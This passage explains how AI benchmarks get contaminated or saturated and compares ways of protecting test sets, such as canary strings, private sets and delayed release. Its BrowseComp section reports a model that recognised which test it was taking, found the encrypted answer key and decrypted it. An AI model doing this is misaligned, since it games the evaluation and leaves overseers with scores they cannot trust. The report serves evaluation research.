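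These results are also too few, and take too much computation, to serve as an ordinary benchmark. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, which amounts to one test question. UQ's most carefully chosen subset has only 25 questions, and a model that solved 3 of them could have a true success rate from about 3% to 31%. Readers can't calculate a success rate from a list of solved problems unless the developer also reports how many it tried. Each problem can be used only once, because later models can train on the published solution.

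### How a set stops being unseen

Benchmarks quickly become easy for new models. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. They say the cause is generally unknown, since better models and exposure to the questions would each produce this pattern.

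A recent test set becomes less protected with each new training cutoff. Its questions can also spread through papers that quote them, blog posts that discuss them, and copies on code-sharing sites. Humanity's Last Exam separately lists results for models released after the test became public, because their developers had access to the questions.

Running the test can also leak it, because testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to the provider, which may keep them. Grading can also reveal the answers. HLE's standard procedure has o3-mini compare each response with the correct answer, so the grading prompt contains both the question and the answer. A tester can avoid this by grading with ordinary code or with an open model on a local computer. The main protection for the questions is a written agreement that the provider won't store them or train on them, but the tester usually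 can't verify that the provider complies.

### Anthropic's BrowseComp investigation

Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reports that Anthropic found 11 cases in which the model's answer came from material about the benchmark. Most were ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that gave the answers. In two, the model worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) lists the decryption as behaviour that undermines the integrity of evaluations.

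The leaks had little effect on the score, which fell from 86.81% to 86.57% after Anthropic blocked them and ran the 11 questions again. The model still got 8 right. Anthropic also found 11 cases in the equivalent test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still got 5 right on a second attempt. In another Sonnet test, an improved search for leaks found 9 cases that the original search had missed, so the true number could be higher than reported.

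Encryption gives little protection if a model can find both the file and the means to decrypt it. Testers can solve this by switching off search if the test doesn't need the web. Otherwise, they have to block known leaks and read the records of what the model looked up.

### Choosing a form of protection

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set | Copies on the web, and answers found by search | The provider may keep the questions | Outsiders can't check the key |
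| Delayed release | The same, while the set is in use | Faults may come to light only after people have relied on the scores | A new set must be ready |
| Marker string | Accidental training on the original file | Copies may lack the string, and developers may not filter for it | Almost none |
| Regular replacement | Ageing and slow leaks | Questions can leak between updates | New questions, and scores that are harder to compare |

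Testers can put a unique marker string, often called a canary, in every file so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. OpenAI recommends using a canary along with password protection. However, canaries depend on every developer's cooperation, and a blog post that quotes a question usually won't include the string.

Keeping a test set private hides its mistakes as well as its answers. Outsiders found many of HLE's faults because the questions were public, and its builders offered rewards for error reports. Outsiders can't audit HLE's private set in the same way, but if it is as hard as the public set, comparing scores on the two can show whether the public score is inflated, as a comparison with GSM1k did for GSM8K.

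Delayed release is the best compromise for the planned test. The tester keeps the questions private while they are in use, then publishes them with the answer key and all the models' answers, so that others can find faults and correct the old scores. Before that release, a public sample of perhaps 20 questions, excluded from scoring, would show readers what the test is like.

Replacing questions makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If Model X scores 60% on the December set and Model Y scores 68% on a new set in June, Y may be better or the new questions may be easier. The cleanest solution is to run X on the new set. If X also scores 68%, Y isn't ahead. This works only if the developer still offers X unchanged, so including an open model in every round helps, because anyone can keep a copy of it.

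Keeping some questions in both sets also helps, but those questions are the most likely to have leaked. If the tester replaces only the questions that models have solved, the test gets harder with each update, and scores can stay flat while models improve. UQ may face this problem, since its builders plan to consider replacing questions once someone solves them. HLE's builders also plan an updated version, HLE-Rolling.

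### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, raise an objection to relying on secrecy. They studied 60 benchmarks and asked how many were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell apart. They compared the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/standard error of the difference

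saturation = exp(−*R*²)

The result is 1 if the two scores are equal and close to 0 if they are far apart. The study counts a result of at least 0.7 as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. It found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and advises test builders not to rely on private sets alone as a long-term defence.

The comparison includes only four private benchmarks. Even a result with none of the four saturated would occur by chance about 7% of the time at the overall saturation rate of 29 in 60. If privacy cut the rate to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. So the study can't rule out a large benefit from privacy.

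The index is also sensitive to how it counts test size. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in the standard error so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. A test with 2,500 questions therefore counts as having 50. If its best score is 90% and its fifth best is 87%, its saturation is 0.80, which is high. With the full 2,500, it would be almost zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the ranking of benchmarks was similar. They also report that larger tests are less saturated, but this is partly because the formula gives tests with more questions a smaller standard error.

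Saturation and contamination are different problems. Models can still get better at the task when a test is private, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation may reflect real mastery. If scores on a private set of recent works rise from 60% to 95% in a year, the tester can mostly rule out recall of published answers. The rise could still come from practice on similar questions or from a leak through the provider, but real progress is a much stronger explanation than it would be for a public test. Secrecy helps keep scores meaningful, but testers still need to add new, harder questions to keep the test hard.

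Akhtar and colleagues found that tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Older benchmarks were also more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but this difference could be due to chance. The study doesn't show how much of the saturation on public tests comes from exposure, because closely bunched scores could mean either that the models learned the subject or that they learned the test questions.
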